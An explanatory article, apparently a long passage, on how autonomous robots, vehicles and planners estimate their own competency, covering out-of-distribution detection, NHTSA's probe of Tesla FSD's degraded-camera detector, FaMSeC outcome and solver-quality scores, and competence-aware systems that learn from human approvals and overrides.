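Engineers train a neural network to interpret images by giving it many labelled pictures. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. This process does not specify what the network should output for a kind of picture that was not among the examples.

*Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) uses the example of a ground vehicle on a simulated moon. The vehicle's network learned to distinguish kinds of terrain, such as smooth ground, bumpy ground and the edge of a crater, from training images that contained no astronauts or equipment. When the vehicle then meets both, its camera is working properly and the picture is clear, but the network has no label for an astronaut.

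The network will still give an answer, and often with high confidence. A typical network computes a score *s* for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*<sub>*c*</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>*c*</sub></sup> / Σ e<sup>*s*<sub>*k*</sub></sup>, summed over all classes *k*

These probabilities always add up to 1, so there is nothing left over for "none of the above". Suppose a white spacesuit produces scores of 6 for smooth ground, 2 for bumpy ground and 1 for a crater's edge. Softmax turns these into 98, 2 and 1 percent (after rounding), so the vehicle classifies the astronaut as smooth ground with 98 percent confidence and may drive into them.

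The camera and the network that interprets its images have separate competency boundaries. Cleaning the lens or adding headlights extends the camera's boundary, but getting the network to recognize astronauts may require adding pictures of them to the training data. Fog can put a system outside both boundaries, because it removes detail from the image and makes the image unlike the training examples. Training on more foggy pictures would help the network interpret such images, but it can't restore detail that never reached the camera.

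### Checking the raw signal

The simplest monitors check the sensor's output without using the network. A program can count the pixels that are pure white, measure how sharp the edges are, or look for a patch that stays the same while the rest of the scene moves, which suggests dirt on the lens. For lidar, it can count how many pulses return an echo. These checks need little computation, and an engineer can tell why one of them raised an alarm.

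Software that checks whether a camera's view is obscured can make mistakes. A blank white wall has as little contrast as fog, and a thin film of water may blur distant cars while leaving nearby edges sharp. According to *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026), Tesla issued software updates so that Smart Summon, a feature that moves a parked car to its owner, would less often miss snow or condensation blocking a camera.

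A car with a second kind of sensor can also compare the two sensors' outputs. If the radar reports a large object 40 metres ahead and the camera network reports an empty road, one of them is wrong. This check resembles the comparison between satellite positions and wheel sensors, and it works best when the same weather doesn't affect both sensors. However, even a perfect check of the raw signal would pass the picture of the astronaut, because the signal itself has no fault.

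### Estimating the network's uncertainty

Another approach is to measure how sure the network should be. Pohland and Tomlin describe three common methods:

- **Bayesian networks** replace each fixed internal number with a range of plausible values. If the answer changes a lot across the range, the network is uncertain.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** runs the same image through one network many times, switching off a different random part of it each time, and measures how much the answers vary.
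- **Ensembles** train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree.

These methods reduce the overconfidence of ordinary networks and help with difficult images of familiar kinds, such as ground that is between smooth and bumpy. Pohland and Tomlin argue that they are not good enough for images that differ a lot from the training data. Five networks in an ensemble, trained on the same pictures, may all have learned that pale, even surfaces are safe to drive on, and would then agree that the spacesuit is safe. Their agreement would be as little evidence of being right as the agreement between the two beacons that gave the robot the same wrong distance because their signals reflected off the same wall.

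### Predicting failures with a separate model

The remaining option is to build a separate model to recognise when the first one is likely to fail. Much of this work is called out-of-distribution detection, which means detecting inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Some detectors measure how far an image is from the training images, and others estimate how probable such an image would be. BAE Systems' MindfuL, an out-of-distribution detector, compares the current scene with stored ones.

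Many of these detectors only label an image as familiar or unfamiliar. That is awkward for a planner, which has to weigh risks, and it ignores the possibility that the network is wrong about a familiar image. Pohland and Tomlin instead estimate a single quantity, the probability that the network's answer is correct. They start from an inequality:

P(correct) ≥ P(correct, if the image is familiar) × P(familiar)

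The right-hand side can be too low because it leaves out answers on unfamiliar images that are correct by luck. An underestimate is reasonable for a safety monitor.

The network's own softmax probability supplies the first factor. For the second, Pohland and Tomlin use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from the list. An autoencoder usually does this well for the kinds of images it trained on and badly for others. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image is the reconstruction loss, ℓ. The calculation goes as follows:

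1. Train the autoencoder on the same images as the perception network.
2. Run it on images held back from training. For each class *c*, record the average loss μ<sub>*c*</sub> and its standard deviation σ<sub>*c*</sub>.
3. For a new image, measure ℓ and compute a familiarity score for each class: *F*<sub>*c*</sub> = 1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ<sub>*c*</sub>)/σ<sub>*c*</sub> − *z*). Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and *z* is a margin that the designer sets.
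4. Average the familiarity scores, weighted by the softmax probabilities, and multiply by the probability of the network's chosen class *ĉ*:

competency score = *p*<sub>*ĉ*</sub> × Σ *p*<sub>*c*</sub> *F*<sub>*c*</sub>

To see how the score behaves, suppose that every class has an average loss of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, that *z* is 2, and that the network gives its chosen class a probability of 95 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

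| Reconstruction loss | Familiarity | Competency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The score stays high over a wide range as the loss rises, then drops steeply. A loss of 0.20 is five standard deviations above average, so a familiar image would almost never produce it, yet it barely lowers the score. With these settings the score can't be the probability of a correct answer, although it may still rank images from safe to unsafe very well.

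Step 4 is also partly circular. Pohland and Tomlin point out that softmax probabilities are valid only for familiar images, but they use these probabilities to help decide whether an image is familiar. This matters little if all classes have similar losses. But if bumpy ground is normally much harder to rebuild than smooth ground, a network that mistakes an astronaut for bumpy ground would compare the loss with too lenient a norm.

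In tests, the score was close to 1 for nearly all images that the network classified correctly, and below 0.3 for most images with unfamiliar objects. Familiar images that the network misclassified mostly scored between 0.3 and 1, so a high score doesn't rule out an error. Pohland and Tomlin compared the method with twelve others. It was about as good at separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar images, and much better at detecting unfamiliar images, with a false positive rate about a tenth of theirs. One would expect this, since softmax already provides most of the information about familiar images and the autoencoder adds information about the rest.

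### Steering around what the network does not know

A low score for a whole image indicates that something is wrong but not where, so Pohland and Tomlin also score each region. A standard algorithm divides the image into segments, and a second model blanks out each segment in turn and reconstructs it from its surroundings. If the reconstruction is poor, the segment is probably unfamiliar. The regional method outperformed most of the seven alternatives tested. It was not much better than PaDiM, but PaDiM's scores are harder to use in a planner because they have no fixed range.

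The planner generates many possible paths and predicts where each would take the vehicle. It lays the paths over the regional map and discards any that cross a region with a score below a threshold. It then picks the remaining path that makes the best progress toward the goal. If no path is left, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away from the unfamiliar region. A simpler version doesn't compare paths and always backs up and turns when a nearby region has a low score.

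Pohland and Tomlin tested six controllers in five simulated situations, such as driving around an astronaut or between two sets of ladders, with ten trials of each:

| Scores used | Response to a low score | Reached the goal in time | Collided at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 70% |
| Whole image | Back up and turn | 10% | 4% |
| Regions | Back up and turn | 90% | 10% |
| Regions | Choose another path | 88% | 8% |
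| Both | Back up and turn | 88% | 2% |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% | 4% |

The whole-image score prevented nearly all collisions by keeping the vehicle from making progress. When an astronaut was in view, the score stayed low and the vehicle kept backing away, even with open ground to one side. Regional scores also kept collisions low, but let the vehicle reach its goal about nine times in ten.

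With 50 trials per controller, the last four collision rates differ by only a few trials, so the table can't show which of these controllers is safest. The gap between 70 percent and 10 percent or less is far too large to be due to chance.

Some collisions remained because the camera has a narrow view and the vehicle has no memory, so it could hit an obstacle that had just left the picture. A more important limit for road vehicles is that the method assumes a particular region of the image causes the trouble, while fog and darkness affect the whole image. Fog could even raise the score, because it turns much of the image into smooth grey, which may be easy for an autoencoder to rebuild, and a low loss counts as a sign of familiarity whatever its cause. Pohland and Tomlin's navigation trials involved unfamiliar objects, so they don't show how the method would perform in bad weather.

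### Tesla's degraded cameras

The most detailed public record of such a monitor on real roads concerns Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. At the same time, Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" to detect when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

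In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the possible defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026, the agency had narrowed this to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A system that can't drive in dense fog may be acceptable if it reliably warns the driver and hands over control in time.

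NHTSA had by then identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

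On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes as required before the agency can pursue a recall. According to a second report from that day with the same title, NHTSA extended the inquiry to about 3.2 million cars and six more incidents. The agency is concerned about both the original detector and an updated one that Tesla began developing in June 2024, the day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA.

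The public part of Tesla's reply is mainly about improvements. Tesla told NHTSA that the updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. In an April 2025 earnings call, the company also said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates degradation from glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail in very bright and very dark areas. It would not recover light that dust or fog has scattered. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the detector update or which cars had it. Tesla also said that limits in its data had kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

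In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, many of them about the detectors. For two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, it asked for the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the alarm threshold, and counts of correct and mistaken alarms. These questions imply that the detectors are learned models. If so, their training data limits what they can reliably detect, and a kind of dust cloud missing from that data could make both the driving software and the detector monitoring it fail.

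The agency also asked about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false alarms and needless braking. A company has good reason to want fewer of these. If the cameras were degraded in one minute out of every 1,000, and a detector caught 95 percent of those minutes but also raised an alarm in 1 percent of normal ones, only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real. Drivers would soon learn to ignore them. Raising the detector's threshold would cut the false alarms, but the system would then miss more real cases or report them later.

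A correct detection can still fail to reach the driver. According to the same letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. NHTSA asked what testing the change was based on. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it first comes into view, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver. A detector that takes several seconds to detect a problem correctly would score well on a count of correct alarms but be of little use on a motorway.

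The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could not see the loose antenna cable. Drivers can see fog, but not how much it affects the software, so if the screen shows no warning, they might reasonably conclude that the cameras are working well enough. Tesla's publicity also suggests this. The letter quotes a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and a reply by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to a complaint about fog, rain and direct sunlight that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla states in a footnote on its website that the system requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA asked whether each of its examples matches what the system can do, and how well customers understand the system's limits in poor visibility.

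Most of Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those on driver alerts, the crashes, photon counting and false alarms. The engineering analysis was still open at that point. The August deadline still applied to the requests for detection distances in fog and for the detectors' error counts.

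Drivers may never see those figures. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep an earlier submission on how FSD performs in reduced visibility confidential, arguing that its release would cause competitive harm. It made the same argument about data on eight incidents in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). Its response to another set of questions is confidential in full, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Some of this material may well reveal how the software works, but a table of detection distances by weather would reveal much less and could help drivers decide whether to switch the system on in fog.

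## Planners: predicting success before a task starts

A robot's delivery can fail even when every sensor works. The deadline may be too tight for any route, or the planner may run out of time before it finds a good one. A planner combines a model of the world, a goal, and an algorithm that searches for actions likely to reach the goal. Since the model predicts the results of actions, the robot can simulate a task many times before setting off and estimate how well the task will go. A dispatcher could use this estimate to decide whether to send the robot.

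### Markov decision processes

Israelsen and colleagues study planners that use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of decisions under uncertainty. In their example of the doughnut truck and the motorcycle gang, it has four parts:

- **States** are the possible positions of the truck and the gang on the road network.
- **Actions** are the truck's options at each step: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put.
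- **Transition probabilities** give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The gang moves partly at random, so the same turn can lead to different results.
- **Rewards** are numbers that encode the goal. The truck loses 100 points for each time step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 if it arrives.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the truck got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The search algorithm, or solver, looks for the policy with the highest value, which is the expected total reward:

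*V* = expected value of (*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Here *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the truck comes to a junction (the numbers are invented). The short road takes three steps, with a 20 percent chance of capture after the first. The long road takes six steps, with a 5 percent chance of capture after the third. Leaving out γ for simplicity, the expected rewards are:

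- short road: 0.80 × (1,000 − 300) + 0.20 × (−1,000 − 100) = 340
- long road: 0.95 × (1,000 − 600) + 0.05 × (−1,000 − 300) = 315

The planner therefore takes the short road.

Real problems are much larger. With 45 junctions, the truck and the gang can be in 45 × 45 = 2,025 combinations of places, and a second gang would raise this to 91,125. Value iteration, an exact method, works through every state and action, which soon takes too long as the number of states grows. Many robots therefore use approximate methods such as Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves from the current state, up to a fixed depth, and picks the move with the best average result. It is fast, but it can miss a good route beyond its search depth.

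### The five factors

Israelsen and colleagues' alternative to the expert-assigned values of the 2015 proposal is called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). It has five factors, each covering a different way for a plan to go wrong:

| Factor | Question | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the software turn the user's wishes into the right goal? | No working version |
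| Model and data validity | Does the model match the real world? | Statistical tests exist, and some robot studies have used one |
| Solver quality | Is the search algorithm good enough for this task? | Working version |
| Outcome assessment | Are the results likely to meet the user's standard? | Working version |
| Past experience | What do earlier runs, by this machine or others, suggest? | No working version |

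The two working versions are the easiest to build because they take the model and the goal as given. The truck can simulate its own driving thousands of times, but simulation can't show whether the model omits an important road or something important the user wants. If the supervisor wants the doughnuts to arrive undamaged and the rewards don't account for damage, the truck could score very well on a route full of potholes. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can check whether a model covers everything the user cares about.

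### Outcome assessment

McGinley and Ahmed, in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, trace the outcome score to a 2016 master's thesis by Matthew Aitken. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The user sets a standard, such as a deadline.
2. The planner simulates the task many times under its chosen policy, with fresh random events in each run.
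3. For each run, the software records how far the result lies above or below the standard.
4. It adds up the gains of the runs that beat the standard and divides by the total number of runs. This average is the upper partial moment, or UPM. The lower partial moment, LPM, is the same average for the shortfalls.
5. It combines the two:

outcome score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

The score runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when none does. Suppose that in ten simulated deliveries, six arrive 5 minutes early, three arrive 1 minute early and one arrives 20 minutes late:

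- UPM = (6 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 3.3 minutes
- LPM = (1 × 20) / 10 = 2.0 minutes
- outcome score = (3.3 − 2.0) / (3.3 + 2.0) ≈ 0.25

Nine runs in ten meet the deadline, but the score is only 0.25 because the late run is very late. UPM minus LPM is the average margin, here 1.3 minutes early. UPM plus LPM is the average distance from the deadline in either direction, here 5.3 minutes. The score is therefore positive whenever the average run is better than the standard, and it gets close to 1 only when the shortfalls are small compared with the gains.

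Whether 0.25 is a sensible score depends on what the customer needs. In the formula, a minute early cancels out a minute late, but a shop that opens at eight may gain nothing from doughnuts that arrive at 7:55. If all lateness is equally bad, a simpler version of the score fits better. It counts each run as a success or a failure and gives (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Israelsen and colleagues recommend this version for tasks that either succeed or fail.

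Capture is harder to handle because a truck that never arrives has no arrival time, so the designer has to choose how late to count it. If the bad run in the example were a capture and the designer counted it as 60 minutes late, LPM would be 6.0 and the score would be −0.29. The score would change from mildly encouraging to mildly discouraging, even though the planner and the roads were the same. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that finding people who can set standards knowledgeably and without bias could be a major undertaking.

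The score also ignores the size of the margin when no run falls short. Ten deliveries that each arrive one second early score 1, and so do ten that each arrive half an hour early. Recomputing the score for a range of deadlines would show the difference. If the deadline were two seconds earlier, the first ten deliveries would score −1, while the other ten would still score 1.

Israelsen and colleagues say that, ideally, a policy with a higher value should also get a higher outcome score. The formula doesn't guarantee this. At the junction described above, with a standard of zero points, the scores are:

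- short road: (560 − 220) / (560 + 220) = 0.44
- long road: (380 − 65) / (380 + 65) = 0.71

The planner takes the short road because that road has the higher expected reward, but the long road scores better because capture is less likely there. A cautious dispatcher might well prefer the long road. A low score can therefore mean that the rewards favour risky routes, and the remedy is then to change the rewards rather than cancel the delivery.

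In Israelsen and colleagues' simulations, the score was lower on harder road networks. They set the standard at zero points, which the truck meets by arriving within ten time steps without being caught. They used the best possible policy and ran 1,000 simulations on each of three networks. The score indicated no chance of success on the network where the truck could not reach its destination without capture. It was still low on the network with few routes and much higher on the one with several ways to escape. On another typical network, 10,000 runs fell into two clusters, arrivals and slightly more common captures, and the score was below zero. A faster computer would not have helped, because the policy was already the best possible.

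### Solver quality

A poor search can also cause a low outcome score. Israelsen and colleagues repeated the simulation on the network with several escape routes, but used a policy that the solver had not finished improving. Every run ended below zero points, so the outcome score was −1. The score was an accurate forecast for that policy, but a dispatcher who saw only the score could easily blame the roads and cancel the delivery when the solver just needed more computing time.

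Solver quality is meant to separate these cases. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, compare it to an athlete's ability rather than the athlete's prediction of the result. A very good athlete may know that the team is too far behind to win, while a weak and naive one may completely misjudge the team's chances.

The ideal way to grade a solver would be to compare its policy with the best possible one. But if the truck could compute the best policy, it would not need an approximate solver. Israelsen and colleagues instead use a trusted solver, which can be any good algorithm with more time, memory or processing power than the truck has on board. Running it before every delivery would be impractical, so they train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict how well it would do:

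1. Before deployment, the trusted solver plans many training tasks, and simulations record the total rewards it earns on each.
2. The surrogate learns to predict the average and spread of these rewards from features of the task, such as the number of junctions.
3. Before a new delivery, the truck simulates its own solver's plan and works out the average and spread of its rewards.
4. The software compares them with the surrogate's prediction for the trusted solver.

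The comparison starts from the Hellinger distance, *H*, which measures how little two distributions overlap. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For two bell curves with averages μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> and standard deviations σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub>,

*H*<sup>2</sup> = 1 − √(2σ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub> / (σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>)) × e<sup>−(μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / 4(σ<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>)</sup>

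If both solvers have a standard deviation of 200 points, *H* is 0.34 when their averages are 200 points apart and 0.82 when they are 600 apart.

The distance doesn't show which solver did better, so the software makes it positive if the truck's solver has the higher average reward and negative if it has the lower one. The distance can also exaggerate small differences. If one solver reliably earns 1 point and the other 2, their rewards barely overlap, but the gap is trivial if rewards on other tasks run from −1,000 to 1,000. The software therefore shrinks the distance when the gap between the averages is small compared with the range of rewards in the training data. It then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means the truck's solver is about as good as the trusted one, 0 means much worse and 2 means much better.

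This scaling has a large effect on the score. In a made-up example by Israelsen and colleagues, the same pair of distributions scores 0.67 if the rewards in the training data span 5 points and 0.002 if they span 0.05. Because the span runs from the lowest reward to the highest, a few outliers could widen it and make a poor solver look nearly as good as the trusted one.

Bell curves also poorly describe the truck's rewards, which form two clusters because the truck usually either arrives or gets caught. Israelsen and colleagues concede that a bell curve can be a poor approximation here, but they find that it is often close enough to be useful.

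The score was tested on two road networks, with tree-search solvers that looked different numbers of moves ahead. On a network of 13 junctions, the trusted solver looked 9 moves ahead. Solvers that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead were about as good, and those that looked 1 to 3 moves ahead were much worse. On a network of 45 junctions, the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and only those that looked 22 and 28 moves ahead came close to it. Solvers that looked 7 and 10 moves ahead did very badly, though they would have been fine on the small network, so a user could not see this competency boundary from the truck's record in a small town.

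On the larger network, the solver that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83, unexpectedly better than those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that those solvers looked far enough ahead to wait near the gang, which lost them points, while the one-move solver kept going. A user who assumed that more planning is always better would have picked a worse solver.

In those tests, the researchers simulated the trusted solver directly. They then trained a surrogate on 341 randomly generated road networks and varied how reliably the truck moved in its chosen direction. The trusted solver planned 8 moves ahead. When the truck went the right way only 25 percent of the time, a solver that planned 3 moves ahead was slightly better than the trusted one, and a solver that planned 1 move ahead was moderately worse. At 75 percent, the 3-move solver was slightly worse and the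 1-move solver much worse. This makes sense because planning ahead helps little when the truck rarely moves in the direction it chose.

A solver with a quality of 1 can still produce a bad plan. In their 2018 paper, Israelsen and colleagues note that the trusted solver will probably do very badly on some tasks, and a solver that did equally badly would still score 1. The surrogate can also be wrong about road networks that differ from its training examples. In the same paper, they recommend that the surrogate also report how uncertain its own prediction is, but the surrogates in both papers output only the average and spread of the trusted solver's rewards.

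### From rewards to results: a learned aircraft

A dispatcher is unlikely to know whether a reward of 300 points is a good result. Designers of aircraft and other machines that learn to act also often adjust the rewards to get the behaviour they want, and every adjustment changes what a score means. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures results that a user can recognise, such as the battery level at the end of a flight.

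The system is a simulated drone with a 2.6-metre wingspan. A neural network learned to predict the drone's motion by training on 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random control movements. The planner uses the network to predict the results of many possible action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again a second later. The drone has 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as possible.

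The score, called generalized outcome assessment, first ranks the possible results from worst to best. If *z* is the rank of a result, *z*\* is the lowest rank the user would accept and *P*(*z*) is the share of simulated runs with that result, then

- upper part = Σ (*z* − *z*\* + 1) × *P*(*z*), summed over results that meet the standard
- lower part = Σ (*z*\* − *z*) × *P*(*z*), summed over results that fall short

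The score is again the upper part minus the lower part, divided by their sum. Without the added 1, runs that only just meet the standard would contribute nothing. Suppose the user wants at least three targets, and out of ten runs, five visit three targets, three visit two and two visit one. The upper part is 0.5, the lower part is 0.7 and the score is −0.17.

Conlon and colleagues propose showing users a verbal label instead of the number. A score above 0.5 is "very good", one between 0.2 and 0.5 is "good", one near zero is "fair" and one below −0.5 is "very bad". They simulated 25 flights in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second:

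| The user's question | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Will it finish with at least 40 percent battery? | Very good | Very bad |
| Will it reach its first target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good | Fair |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

Separate answers are more useful here than one score for the whole mission. An operator who only needs a quick look at one target can launch in the wind, while one who needs a battery reserve should wait. The spread of the results also matters, because the averages differ little. The drone visited an average of 3 targets in calm air and 2.5 in wind, but the number hardly varied in calm air and ranged from none to four in wind.

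Twenty-five simulated flights are a small sample for a label such as "very good". Even if all of them succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11 percent. How the designer groups the results can also change the label. Suppose half of the flights end with 41 percent battery and half with 30 percent, and the user wants at least 40. If each percentage point has its own rank, the score is −0.67, or "very bad". If there are only two ranks, enough battery and too little, the score is 0, or "fair".

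The wind made the drone perform worse, which Conlon and colleagues call expected and obvious. They wanted to show that the score responds to the wind. The runs behind the score came from the same simulator that supplied the network's training data, and there were no live flights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the forecasts would hold for a real aircraft. Each set of simulations took about 47 seconds, which is fine before launch but too slow for reassessing a 60-second mission in flight if the drone can't stop in mid-air.

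### Learning limits from approvals and overrides

A machine can also learn where its limits lie from the people who supervise it. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a planner that chooses how much human help to use along with each action. It has four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the person does | What the machine can learn from |
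|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out the action | How the person does it |
| Verified | Approves or rejects the action in advance | Approvals and rejections |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | Overrides, or their absence |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No human feedback |

The planner keeps a running estimate of how likely each response is in each situation and picks the level with the lowest expected penalty, which includes the person's time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking a dispatcher to approve a street crossing has a penalty of 3 units, supervision has a penalty of 1 unit and an override adds another 10. If the dispatcher overrides the robot in 10 percent of crossings, supervision averages 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units, so the robot should stop asking for approval. At 30 percent, supervision averages 4 units and the robot should keep asking.

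Trying a higher level of autonomy could be dangerous, so the planner must first get a person's permission. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, the planner will eventually settle on the best level for each situation. In a simulated driving task in *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020), this took about 30 trips and 50 pieces of feedback, and the expected cost fell from about 25 to about 10. The team also tested an early version on a prototype self-driving car.

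Basich and colleagues define competence as the optimal level of autonomy for an action, given perfect knowledge of how the person will respond. It therefore depends on the person as well as the machine. A capable robot would have low competence if a nervous dispatcher overrode every crossing. A dispatcher who overtrusts the robot is more worrying, because approving everything would teach the robot that it needs no supervision, and it would then get no further feedback that could correct the mistake.

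FaMSeC scores don't have this problem, since they compare predicted results with a fixed standard. They can also be ready before the first delivery, whereas a competence-aware system needs dozens of human responses. A competence-aware system uses what it learns to decide when to involve a person, while FaMSeC scores help a person make the decisions, as in the study of 255 people that McGinley and Ahmed describe.

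### When the model of the world is wrong

Outcome assessment and solver quality both rely on simulations of the planner's own model. If the model is wrong, the scores can be confident and wrong. Suppose the truck's model has the gang riding around at random. In the simulations, the gang catches the truck in 10 percent of runs. A successful run earns 600 points and a capture costs 1,300 (invented numbers), so

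outcome score = (0.9 × 600 − 0.1 × 1,300) / (0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 1,300) = 0.61

On Conlon and colleagues' scale, this is "very good". But fuel has become expensive, and the gang now saves petrol by waiting in ambush at places that are hard to escape from. Israelsen and colleagues mention this as a change that designers might not foresee. The truck would still report 0.61, whatever the true chance of capture:

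| True chance of capture | Score with a correct model | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 40% | −0.18 | 0.61 |
| 60% | −0.53 | 0.61 |

More simulations would not help, because even a million runs would only give a more precise estimate of what happens if the gang rides at random. Solver quality would not reveal the error either, because the trusted solver plans with the same model. Both solvers could send the truck past the ambush, and solver quality would be 1.

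Errors in sensing have a similar effect. Israelsen and colleagues' scores don't account for them, so if the parcel robot's receiver gives a position on the street when the robot is in the lobby, the planner simulates the delivery from the street. The resulting score may be high and correct for a delivery from the street, but the robot will start from the lobby.

The framework partly protects against this. The outcome score is only as reliable as the solver and the model, so a low score for model validity should make a user doubt a high outcome score. But Israelsen and colleagues call the protection limited, because most of the data still come from the machine's own model of the task. The usual check on a model is to compare its predictions with records of real runs, but no such records exist for a truck's first trip through a new road network, when a dispatcher most needs a forecast.

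A designer could reduce the risk by computing the score under several models, such as ones where the gang roams, chases or waits in ambush. If the scores range from 0.61 to −0.53, the dispatcher learns that the forecast depends on what the gang does. This method only covers possibilities that somebody has thought of. Comparing predictions with events during the delivery could catch some of the others.

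Human feedback can also reveal gaps in the model. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a delivery robot that asks for permission to open doors. A person approves the half of its requests that involve light doors and rejects the half that involve heavy ones. The robot's model doesn't include door size, so the decisions appear random. Similarly, if a robot judges crosswalks only by the number of nearby vehicles, a supervisor's decisions may appear inconsistent because the supervisor also considers visibility, weather and the time of day.

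The method assumes that people respond consistently apart from a little noise. If the planner can't predict the response in some situation with enough confidence, the software treats this as a sign that the model lacks a feature. It then searches the measurements that the robot's sensors already take but the planner doesn't use, and adds those that best separate approvals from rejections. Adding door size to the model separates the approvals, which were all for light doors, from the rejections, which were all for heavy ones. In a simulated delivery task, the improved system found the missing features and incurred lower penalties than a system with a fixed model.

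The assumption of consistency may fail if several dispatchers share the work, because two people with different standards also produce feedback that looks random. The method can add only what the sensors measure. If people reject some doors because the floor behind them is wet, and no sensor detects water, the robot will detect that its predictions are poor but can't identify the reason.

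## Noticing during the task that predictions no longer hold

The parcel robot's forecast may be right when the robot leaves at nine o'clock but wrong by half past. Someone parks a van across the pavement, a lift breaks down, a wheel picks up grit, or the recipient asks for delivery to another floor. If the chance of such a change is 2 percent per minute, a half-hour delivery has only a 55 percent chance of ending under the conditions the forecast assumed. A change can also make the task easier, and then an outdated forecast may lead the dispatcher to steer by hand unnecessarily.

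The simulations behind a forecast usually take too long to rerun every few seconds, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to tell that a forecast no longer holds. A robot can check whether its software's assumptions are still true, or whether its measurements still match its predictions.

### Checking what the software assumes

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called assumption-alignment tracking. The designer lists what each program in the robot assumes and writes a small check for each assumption. The robot then learns from past runs how the check results relate to its performance.

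Their test case is a simulated robot that has to reach its charger in a maze within a time limit, guided by a camera overhead. It has three programs, and these are some of their assumptions:

| Program | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Mapper | The camera image is recent and has little noise; the robot is blue, the charger is red, and nothing else has those colours |
| Planner | Nothing moves except the robot; a path exists, and the search can find it within 1,500 steps |
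| Controller | The wheels respond to commands, turn at the expected speed and drive the robot straight |

Other checks look at what the programs produce, such as whether the map stays consistent and whether the robot is getting closer to the charger. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, extended the method and tested it on a real robot. In their version, the prediction works like this:

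1. Each check gives a result at every time step, and the software smooths the results so that one noisy reading doesn't matter much.
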